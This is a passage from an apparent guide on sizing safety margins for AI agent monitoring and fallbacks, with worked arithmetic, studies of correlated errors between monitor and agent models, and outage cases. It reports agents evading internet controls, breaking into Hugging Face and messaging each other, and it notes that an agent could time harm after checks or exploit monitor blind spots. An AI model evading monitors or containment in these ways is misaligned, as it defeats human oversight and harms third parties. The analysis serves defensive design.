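7. **If the margin is unaffordable or infinite, change the design first.** Add a different kind of safeguard, slow the system down or restrict what it can reach. Assume partial failure only if there is evidence for how much of the safeguard would still work.
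8. **Write down what would reopen the decision.** This might be a new capability, a failed check or a revised estimate. Keep the means to restore the larger margin, as the NRC's outline would have required of reactor operators.

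## Sizing for an AI monitor that catches nothing

Actions before halt, the AI counterpart of a train's stopping distance, depend on how fast the system works and how long the response takes:

actions before halt = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, takes 20 actions a minute. Its monitor raises an alarm ten minutes after the first harmful action, a member of staff takes five minutes to judge the alarm, and shutting the agent down takes one more. In those 16 minutes the agent takes 320 actions. If the monitor raises no alarm, the agent carries on until an independent check finds the problem. With a daily check, that could take 1,440 minutes, during which the agent would take 28,800 actions, 90 times as many.

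A faster monitor reduces only the smaller figure. Cutting detection from ten minutes to one would reduce it from 320 actions to 140 and leave the 28,800 unchanged.

The larger figure assumes that the harm starts just after a check. If it started at a random moment, the average would be 14,400 actions, but an agent that knew the timetable could start just after a check. The figure is optimistic in assuming that the daily check finds the problem the first time and that staff act at once. If they take an hour, the agent takes another 1,200 actions. The figure also covers only one agent, and fifty copies with the same fault could take 1.44 million actions in a day.

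*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives targets for monitoring the models OpenAI trains and tests internally. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 1,200 in that hour, plus whatever it did before the system detected the activity.

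### Making the larger figure bearable

A developer who assumes that the monitor catches nothing has to limit the harm that 28,800 actions can do. Suppose a retailer's agent can issue a £5 refund with each action. The retailer loses at most £1,600 if the monitor works, but could lose £144,000 if it catches nothing.

A spending limit of £10,000 a day would cap the loss however many actions the agent takes, but it would delay some genuine refunds on busy days. If they reach £12,000, the last £2,000 has to wait. The payment system should enforce the limit, because one fault could remove both protections if the monitor's software enforced it. The limit also has to cover all the agents together, since ten agents with separate limits could lose £100,000 a day. And if the limit resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong in the evening could spend two days' allowance before the next check.

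If actions are reversible, staff can undo the harm after they find it. The retailer could hold each refund for 26 hours before the money leaves, which allows a day until the next check and two hours to respond. A 24-hour hold would be too short, because the earliest refunds would go out as the check began. Customers would wait an extra day for their money. Holding deleted files mainly takes storage, so a developer can usually hold them for longer.

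Narrow permissions limit what the agent can reach. If it can refund only the 200 orders assigned to it that day, once each, it can lose no more than £1,000. But some genuine tasks will fall outside its permissions. If 2 per cent of 500 daily tasks do, ten customers each day have to wait for a person. In research, restrictions can delay much more work. After tightening the isolation of its research systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI still had "a significant number of workloads" paused in mid-August. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

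More frequent independent checks directly reduce the number of actions. The table assumes each check takes ten minutes and the agent waits during it.

| Time between checks | Most actions with a silent monitor | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 28,800 | 0.7% |
| 4 hours | 4,800 | 4% |
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 14% |
| 16 minutes | 320 | 38% |

Matching the working monitor's 320 actions by this method would reduce the agent's output by more than a third. Moving from daily to four-hourly checks cuts exposure by five-sixths and output by about 3 per cent. For the retailer, a spending limit is probably better still, because it doesn't reduce output on an ordinary day.

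This arithmetic does not help with harm that takes only one action, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, because an agent limited to 320 actions can still take that one. A monitor that raises the alarm afterwards gives no protection against such harm even when it works perfectly, so the developer has to block the action beforehand or withhold the permission it requires.

### How a monitor comes to catch nothing

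Even an excellent monitor catches nothing if it is not running. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. An OpenAI security alert about unusual activity prompted an investigation on 19 July. In the eleven days from 8 to 19 July, an agent working at the example's 20 actions a minute could have taken about 317,000 actions.

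OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, and more than a week before the actual alert. This supports running monitors everywhere, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would catch something new, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

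A monitor also catches nothing in the traffic it doesn't cover. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents was unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. That percentage describes coding traffic, but the July incident happened in evaluations, so a developer who quotes a coverage figure should say what it is a percentage of. The share of traffic may also be a poor measure of the share of risk, because people are more likely to forget to install monitoring on unusual set-ups.

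In METR's report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system as of 21 July. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that gave tools to models at or above the level of one called Sol. For the stronger Astra models, it required monitoring for all use with tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

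The October system has four automated layers. Probes check the model's internal activity for warning signs, a second model reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks further, and a fuller automated investigation follows before people respond. In the August description, the probes run on every token (a small piece of text the model produces) and pass possible problems upwards. This saves computation, but an incident that the probes miss may never reach the more capable layers. If the probes catch 95 per cent of harmful runs and each of the next three layers correctly passes on 98 per cent of those it receives, only 89 per cent reach people. OpenAI also audits samples of its current traffic, which is one way to find what the probes missed.

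An overloaded monitor becomes slow before it becomes useless. Suppose 15 alarms arrive each hour and staff can clear 12. After eight hours, 24 alarms are waiting, and a new one waits two hours to be opened. At 20 actions a minute, the agent takes another 2,400 actions in that time. If the queue keeps growing, a new alarm will eventually wait longer than the daily check would have taken.

People may also receive a warning without acting on it. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access and agents leaving each other messages. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected software and resumed the tests, and within days the agents found another way out.

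From outside, a monitor that is off looks much like one with nothing to report. As in block working, a developer can make the agent stop unless the monitor regularly confirms that it has checked the latest actions. Switching off or overloading the monitor then stops the agent instead of letting it run unchecked. If the monitor is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, the agent loses about 14 minutes of work a day.

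Staff should also test the monitor with known harmful examples and check whether the alarm reaches the right person. The test has to cover the whole route from the agent to that person, because an example pasted directly into the monitor would bypass a broken connection to the agent, much as the sander test at Talerddig bypassed the faulty parts. But neither tests nor confirmations help much if the monitor receives the harmful action and wrongly approves it, which is most likely when the monitor and the agent share blind spots.

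### Models that make the same mistakes

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies. They treat whether a monitor covers everything, whether it can detect misbehaviour and whether it can be trusted as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

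For the second of these claims, a monitor's general accuracy can be misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the chance of accepting bad work as Pr(W) × Pr(V | W), where W means the worker is wrong and V means the verifier accepts the result. Suppose an agent gets 1 task in 100 wrong. If its monitor accepts 1 in 20 of those errors, bad work gets through once in 2,000 tasks. If the monitor is prone to the same errors as the agent and accepts half of them, bad work gets through once in 200 tasks. A test set of errors from other sources would not reveal the difference.

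Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

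Buying the monitor from another company would have reduced this agreement only a little. Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first set, and 7 points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first set, where, by the study's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed nearly 14 points more often than an average pair. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

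These percentages show how often two models agree when both are wrong, but a developer needs the monitor's miss rate, which is how often it is wrong when the agent is. Another part of the study comes closer to measuring this by using some models as judges of others' answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

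Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. It builds on an older formula:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91 per cent, k is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of the 1 per cent expected with independent errors. The new measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

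Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

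The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The evidence is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, which is a very different task from judging whether an agent should have deleted a file. But if the trend also holds for monitoring, past success with a separate monitor would be a poor guide to how well the next generation of models will check each other.

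#### Adding more monitors

Extra monitors add less when they make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to, using the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on two of three datasets, and the panel led by 0.2 percentage points on the third.

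*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem in a different field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote sometimes overruled models that had the correct answer.

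A monitoring panel can stop the agent when any one member flags an action, rather than taking a vote, so a problem that only one model detects is still caught. This causes more false alarms. If four monitors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of actions, and do so independently, together they interrupt nearly 4 per cent.

The evidence is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding. If overlap means the errors two models had in common divided by all the errors either made, and the models erred equally often, each would still make about 30 per cent of another's errors. If the judges were independent and each wrong 10 per cent of the time, that figure would be only 10 per cent.

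The coding result also mixes two kinds of error. OpenAI's model was too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge and a lenient one will rarely make the same error, which reduces the overlap. But a developer sizing a margin cares mainly about the failures that both judges let through, and the overlap between the two lenient judges might be higher.

Checkers that work in different ways may be better than more models doing the same job. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks each step of an argument with two models that judged the argument as a whole. The three made errors on 15 problems between them, and at least one was right on 13 of those. The sample is small, but the result fits what happened at Salisbury, where the backup controls relied on the same grip as the main ones. Similarly, two different models reading the same falsified log may both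 conclude that nothing happened. A useful second check would look at the bank balance or the files themselves rather than the log.

The cases that every monitor misses limit how reliable the whole system can be. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives an example in which a shared blind spot of 10 per cent keeps reliability at or below 91 per cent, however many checks a developer adds. It also cites a proof that comparing models in pairs is not enough to determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, if three monitors each miss 10 per cent of cases and every pair jointly misses 2 per cent, all three might miss the same 2 per cent or never fail together. To find out, the developer has to run all three on the same cases and count the ones they all miss.

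*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated the effect of extra checking. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots, and letting any one of them reject an answer, cut the lasting error rate from 25 to 14 per cent with four times as many checks. Randomly auditing 40 per cent of answers cut it only to 22 per cent, because most audits went to cases the verifier already handled well. Four real models would probably achieve less than the simulated four, because the studies of real models give good reason to doubt that their blind spots are independent.

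### How many clean tests are enough

A developer who wants credit for a monitor has to show how rarely it misses. If its true miss rate is p, the probability that it catches every harmful example in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, the same 95 per cent upper limit as for the reactor pipes, applied here to the miss rate.

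The table applies the limit to the earlier example, in which a caught agent takes 320 actions and a missed one takes 28,800.

| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Average actions before halt at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3,168 |
| 300 | 1% | 605 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 348 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few hundred tests. After 300, the possible misses add fewer actions to the average than the ordinary response time does. One miss in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Retraining the monitor on the missed example and repeating the same tests would not restore the old limit, because that example would now be in the monitor's training data.

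The tests have to be independent. If a team writes 30 scenarios and rewords each a hundred times, it has 3,000 tests but may have little more evidence than 30 tests would give, since a monitor that fails on one version of a scenario will probably fail on the others.

The test cases also have to resemble the cases the monitor will handle in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, in limited internal use, in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI's tests were of the model, but tests of a monitor can have the same gap. Three thousand clean results on ten-minute tasks are little evidence of how a monitor will perform on a task that runs for a week.

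A monitor may offer more protection than its miss rate suggests, because it usually has more than one chance to catch a problem. If it catches only a tenth of harmful actions and its misses are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one in 29. This advantage disappears when the misses share a cause, since a monitor that doesn't recognise the first harmful refund will probably pass the next 28,799 as well. Developers should therefore measure detection over whole incidents rather than single actions.

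### What monitoring costs

The most direct burden of monitoring is the computing power it uses. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a good deal between kinds of work. With a fixed supply of chips, the models would do about 17 per cent less work. OpenAI's layered design should limit the extra computation, because the investigators, which need more computing power than the probes, run only on what the probes pass on.

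How much a monitor delays an agent depends on whether it reviews actions before or after they happen. Reviewing them afterwards doesn't slow the agent down but leaves time for harm. If the monitor takes one second to approve each action beforehand, an agent that acts every three seconds will act every four, and its output will fall by a quarter. Reviewing only the one action in 20 that could do serious harm would reduce the loss to under 2 per cent, but the developer would have to identify those actions correctly.

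False alarms can be a bigger burden than either. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless actions. An agent taking 28,800 actions a day would then stop about 29 times, and if a person needed five minutes to clear each stop, the agent would lose 2.4 hours, a tenth of its day. If only one action in 100,000 is harmful, staff would see about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might well stop reading them carefully. OpenAI's August post gives the 20 per cent figure for computation but no false-alarm rate.

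Stricter combinations of checks make this worse. In *Theoria*, requiring the step-by-step checker and a whole-argument judge to agree raised precision by four or five percentage points, to about 95 per cent, but the pair covered only 42 to 47 per cent of the problems. An agent under a similar rule would need a person or another attempt for more than half its work.

### Full failure or a measured rate

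A margin sized for a monitor that catches nothing still holds if the monitor is off, overloaded or unable to detect the problem, but it can be stricter than necessary when the monitor works well. In the retailer's case, suppose genuine refunds on busy days can reach £25,000, and delays from the £10,000 limit cost £2,000 a year in complaints and staff time. Raising the limit to £25,000 would remove the delays, but would let a runaway agent take an extra £15,000 if the monitor missed it.

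If the agent goes wrong once a year and the monitor catches nothing, the higher limit costs an average of £15,000 a year to save £2,000, so the retailer should keep the lower one. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of incidents, the average cost falls to £150 a year. The decision changes at a miss rate of about 13 per cent. By the rule of three, 23 representative tests without a miss would be enough to show that the monitor's miss rate is below that.

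The test result is only one part of the miss rate, however. Suppose the monitor covers 99 per cent of the agent's activity, runs 99.5 per cent of the time and catches 99 per cent of the incidents it sees, and staff act promptly on 98 per cent of its alarms. Multiplying these rates gives a 95.6 per cent chance of stopping an incident, so the overall miss rate is 4.4 per cent, not the 1 per cent found in testing. The higher limit is still worthwhile at that rate, but it would not be if staff acted promptly on only 85 per cent of alarms, because the same monitor would then have a miss rate of 17 per cent.

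The retailer can rely on this calculation because the worst outcome is a known sum that it can survive. But if an agent could destroy a hospital's only copy of its patient records, even a 1 per cent miss rate would be hard to accept, because the average over many incidents means little to a hospital that could lose all its records in one. Here the developer should assume the monitor will catch nothing, and either limit the agent's permissions or keep a copy the agent cannot reach. A second copy is cheap and would take very little work.

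Credit is also hard to justify where the agent might deliberately exploit the monitor's weaknesses. For ordinary, recoverable mistakes, crediting the monitor at its measured rate is reasonable, provided the developer calculates that rate for the whole route from action to halt and measures it again whenever the agent or the monitor changes. A new model in either role can introduce a new shared blind spot.

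## Sizing fallbacks for the day everything needs them

When a monitor stops an agent, or stops working itself, a fallback has to handle the agent's work. The fallback's job depends on whether the agent can safely stop. A refund agent can stop at almost any time because customers just wait longer for their money, but an agent that sorts emergency calls can't, because people still need ambulances.

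The refund agent's fallback is a safe state, which it has to reach without outside help and stay in until someone is free to deal with it. The emergency calls need a replacement service, such as staff with telephones and paper forms. The staff have to take over before callers come to harm, and there must be enough of them for the busiest hour. If calls peak at 200 an hour and each person can handle ten an hour, the centre needs 20 people on standby.

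Many systems can't stop safely at once, but they only have to keep running until they reach a safe stopping point. An aircraft has to fly until it reaches a runway. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable, so it needs time to finish or undo the step it is on.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers lost power at one point and that driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, stopped mid-ride. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

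Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They can do this on their own, but sometimes request human confirmation that the choice is safe. With nearly a third of the city dark, many cars sent requests at about the same time. This "concentrated spike" created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

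Waymo also reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could clearly handle the junctions, but Waymo gave no figures for requests, delays or blocked streets, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. Even if long delays were 1 per cent as common as successful crossings, they would have blocked a junction about 70 times.

Stopping protected a car's passengers and anyone about to cross in front of it, but it was much less safe for a city that needed its streets clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free one car before they could move the next, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

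As the power cut continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Some districts got power back that night, but SFist (2025) reported that others waited three days.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Three days after this one, it announced a software update that would give all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

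The update reduces the number of requests instead of adding people to answer them. That is probably the right choice, but it means relying more on the car's software to make decisions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake might bring down the phone network as well as the traffic lights, leaving the cars unable to request help.

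Waymo's later problems had different causes. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of its cars in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), so waiting was safe only while the batteries lasted.

On 18 November, Waymo put fewer cars on the road ahead of a storm, but some still got stuck on flooded streets. It paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Before the next storms, it paused the whole San Francisco service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). This cost the company every fare in the city, but no car needed rescuing. None of these events was a large power cut, so they provide little evidence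 about the December update.

### Paying for helpers or making systems wait

Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles or software agents, and on average 2 per cent of them need a person's help at any moment, which is enough work for 20 helpers. If the problems are independent, more than 20 will need help about 44 per cent of the time, but 35 helpers would be enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

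A shared failure, such as a power cut, might raise the proportion to 60 per cent. The company would then need 600 helpers. The 15 extra people who covered almost all the ordinary variation would make little difference.

The table assumes that each request takes two minutes and that all 600 arrive together. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five employees, and each costs £40,000 a year.

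| Helpers on duty | Longest wait for help to begin | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 minutes | £4 million |
| 35 | 34 minutes | £7 million |
| 600 | None | £120 million |

Going from 20 helpers to 600 costs an extra £116 million a year. If a taxi earns £30 an hour, the whole fleet would have to stand idle for about 3,900 hours a year to lose that much in fares. Equipping every vehicle to wait safely might cost £5,000 each, a one-time total of £5 million.

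That comparison leaves out the people stuck behind the taxis. If each of the 600 taxis delays 50 people, and their time is worth £10 an hour, the delays cost £300,000 an hour, ten times the lost fares. The company could still afford about 350 hours of waiting a year, nearly five times the length of the longest part of the San Francisco power cut. But calculations like this don't account for a fire engine that can't get through, so the taxis have to wait where they don't block the road.

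The table also assumes that each taxi requests help only once, but a taxi that keeps driving will soon reach another dark signal. If every taxi sends a request every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and 20 helpers can clear only ten of them. The queue grows until the power returns, unless the taxis stop driving or the software handles nine out of ten requests without a helper.

The same problem can develop unnoticed as a fleet grows. With 100 vehicles and 20 helpers, a failure affecting 60 per cent of the fleet leaves the last vehicle waiting four minutes. If the fleet grows to 1,000 and the number of helpers stays the same, the wait becomes 58 minutes. On ordinary days, 20 helpers would still look roughly sufficient.

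Some vehicles can't wait, so the company still needs helpers. If 5 per cent of the 600 have stopped on a level crossing or are carrying a sick passenger, there are 30 urgent cases. A team of 35 can start on all 30 at once if the system puts them at the front of the queue. The system should also prioritise any car that is trapping others.

Reserves also limit the wait. A car with 9 kilowatt-hours left in its battery, using 1.5 kilowatts for its computers and heating, can wait six hours. It would run flat long before a three-day power cut ended, so it has to park somewhere safe while it still has enough power to get there.

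Software agents can usually wait more easily, because a paused agent uses little power and doesn't block a road. But it may have locked a file that others need or left a payment half made. Developers therefore have to build in points where the agent can stop cleanly, and make sure it can reach the next one without help.

### A driver who never answers

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes a similar assumption about human help. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. When the car can't continue, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself in a "minimum risk manoeuvre".

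The timings are as follows.

- The demand has to become more insistent within 4 seconds.
- The manoeuvre can begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand starts, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once.
- The car should aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on.

Ten seconds is a minimum, which gives the driver a chance to take over. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the regulation also sets a limit at the other end. The demand has to come early enough for the car to reach a standstill before the event if the driver never responds. At speed v in metres a second, the shortest distance that allows for this is:

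d = 10v + v²/(2 × 4)

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 while braking. It therefore has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h it needs about 201 metres.

This rule assumes the driver won't respond at all, although most drivers presumably would. The assumption is acceptable because its only drawback is an earlier warning. The regulation is less strict about the car in front. Like RSS, it assumes that car will brake at full power but not stop instantly.

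The regulation does rely on the automated car. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h. The car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movement, and may take up to 30 seconds after the last ones to classify the driver as unavailable. It can then warn the driver for 15 seconds before issuing the demand. With the ten-second wait and nine seconds of braking included, the car has to drive safely for about 64 seconds and more than two kilometres without an available driver.

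A car that can't change lanes during the manoeuvre may stop in its own lane, so the regulation doesn't allow such a car to operate above 60 km/h. But even a well-designed stop works less well when hundreds of cars make it at once. The regulation lists bad weather among the events likely to require a takeover, and a sudden downpour could affect every automated car on the same stretch of motorway.

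Developers can apply the same rule to an agent that needs a person's approval. If nobody answers within a set time, the agent should treat the silence as a refusal, save its work and stop, as it should when its monitor stops sending confirmations.

### More than 18 days without a model

Sometimes the missing component is the AI model itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to stop any foreign national from using either model. The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

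The order did not cover American citizens. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A designer who had planned for only some users to lose access would have underestimated the failure.

The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9.58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9.59. Users got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model. Willison knew about the announcement by 9.01, so a customer who saw the news then had about an hour on a Friday night to prepare.

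Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of more than 18 days. Customers who used it through other companies' cloud platforms waited longer.

There is little direct evidence of how customers coped. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail while new requests quietly fell back to another model. Customers would notice the failed sessions, but staff whose requests fell back could keep working without realising that they were using a weaker model.

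Some customers may have switched to other companies' models because of the withdrawal, but the ranking reported by Fortune (2026) is poor evidence that they did. It showed Chinese models in the top four places the previous week on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Most of that week came before the withdrawal, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there.

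The withdrawal was also a mild test, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. If the model had been available for a year, they would have rewritten their instructions to suit it, and perhaps given it work that no older model could do.

The length of the suspension matters as much as its suddenness. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks an hour, and the company plans to queue the work whenever the model fails. This is sensible for a one-hour failure. But after 18 days, 4.3 million tasks are waiting, and if the agents can work only 25 per cent faster than usual, they need another 72 days to catch up.

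### When the second model fails too

Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement and remained available throughout the suspension, but it was not always reliable. On 16 June, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models had an error rate of around 10 per cent for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 then averaged the same rate for another 80 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). A week later, Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) recorded a problem affecting the company's website, coding tool and programming interface together.

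The incidents are better evidence of a common-cause failure than of a problem caused by customers moving over from Fable 5, since models from one supplier may share computers, login systems and software. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar problem on 6 June, before Fable 5 was released.

A 10 per cent error rate can make an agent fail nearly all its tasks. If a task takes 50 calls to the model and the agent never retries, it will finish about one task in 200. If it tries each call up to three times, and the errors are independent, it will finish 95 per cent. But those retries add about 11 per cent to the supplier's load, which worsens the overload if that is what is causing the errors.

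Buying the same model through another company doesn't help when the supplier withdraws it. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to remove both models for "all users in all regions". Using models from two suppliers on the same cloud avoids that problem, but a fault in the cloud's network or login system could still cut off both.

Two suppliers in the same country can also share a legal risk. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the American government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A customer who had planned to switch from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's might have found both unavailable.

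*Total Recall*, from the business research firm Forrester, advises companies to look at suppliers in other regions and to explore running models on their own computers. A supplier can't switch off a model that a company runs itself. But the company has to own or rent enough computers for its full workload, and most of them may stand idle until the main model fails.

When a supplier fails, all its customers need fallbacks at the same time. Suppose one supplier serves half the market, two others serve a quarter each, and all three run at 80 per cent of capacity. If the largest fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each faces demand equal to 160 per cent of its capacity. To absorb this, both would have to run at half capacity in normal times, like the two parallel power lines under N-1. A customer with an account at another supplier but no reserved capacity may get through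 a small failure but be turned away in a large one.

### Testing a fallback at full load

A small test can show that a fallback works without showing that it is big enough. If a company tests 50 of its 1,000 vehicles with all 20 helpers on duty, a failure affecting 60 per cent produces 30 requests, and the last vehicle waits two minutes. The same failure across the whole fleet would produce 600 requests, and the last vehicle would wait 58 minutes.

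The company can easily correct this by reducing the number of helpers too. With 50 vehicles and one helper, the 30 requests take an hour to clear and the last vehicle again waits 58 minutes. The test then reproduces the queue, but it still can't show whether the phone network, the depots or the streets would cope with the whole fleet. The company could test the phone network by having every parked vehicle send a request at the same time.

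AI developers can usually go further without affecting customers. They can record an hour of requests from the busiest day, send them all to the fallback model, then check the answers and discard them. The replay should include retries and any work that would have built up before the switch. To test the switch itself, they have to cut off the main model where the agents normally reach it, rather than start the fallback by hand.

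Forrester recommends testing fallback models before they are needed and listing every process tied to one particular model. Cutting off the main model is a good way to check the list, because any dependent process left off it will stop working.

Staff should measure how long the switch takes, how much work the fallback completes, how many of its answers are wrong and how many requests for human help it makes. A weaker model may make more of these requests, so losing the main model could also overload the staff.

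Suppose the company with 10,000 tasks an hour runs a drill every three months, switching to its fallback for two hours. The fallback gets 5 per cent of tasks wrong instead of 2 per cent, so each drill causes 600 extra mistakes, which cost £2 each to correct. Engineers' time adds £2,400, bringing the cost to £3,600 a drill, or £14,400 a year. If an undone task costs 50p, an hour without a working fallback costs £5,000, so the drills pay for themselves if they prevent three such hours a year.

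Reserved capacity is likely to cost much more than the drills. At £2,000 a day it would come to £730,000 a year. An 18-day loss with no fallback would cost the company about £2.2 million, so on these figures it should pay for a full reserve only if it expects such a loss at least once every three years. If only a tenth of the tasks are urgent, it could reserve capacity for those at about £73,000 a year and accept that the rest will wait or go undone.

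A company can also send a small share of its everyday work to the fallback. Anthropic does something similar by using Opus 4.8 to handle requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. Regular use reveals broken connections and outdated instructions within hours instead of at the next drill. It doesn't show whether the fallback has enough capacity, so the company still needs to repeat the full-load test whenever its fleet or workload grows substantially.

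## Testing a model as if its safeguards had failed

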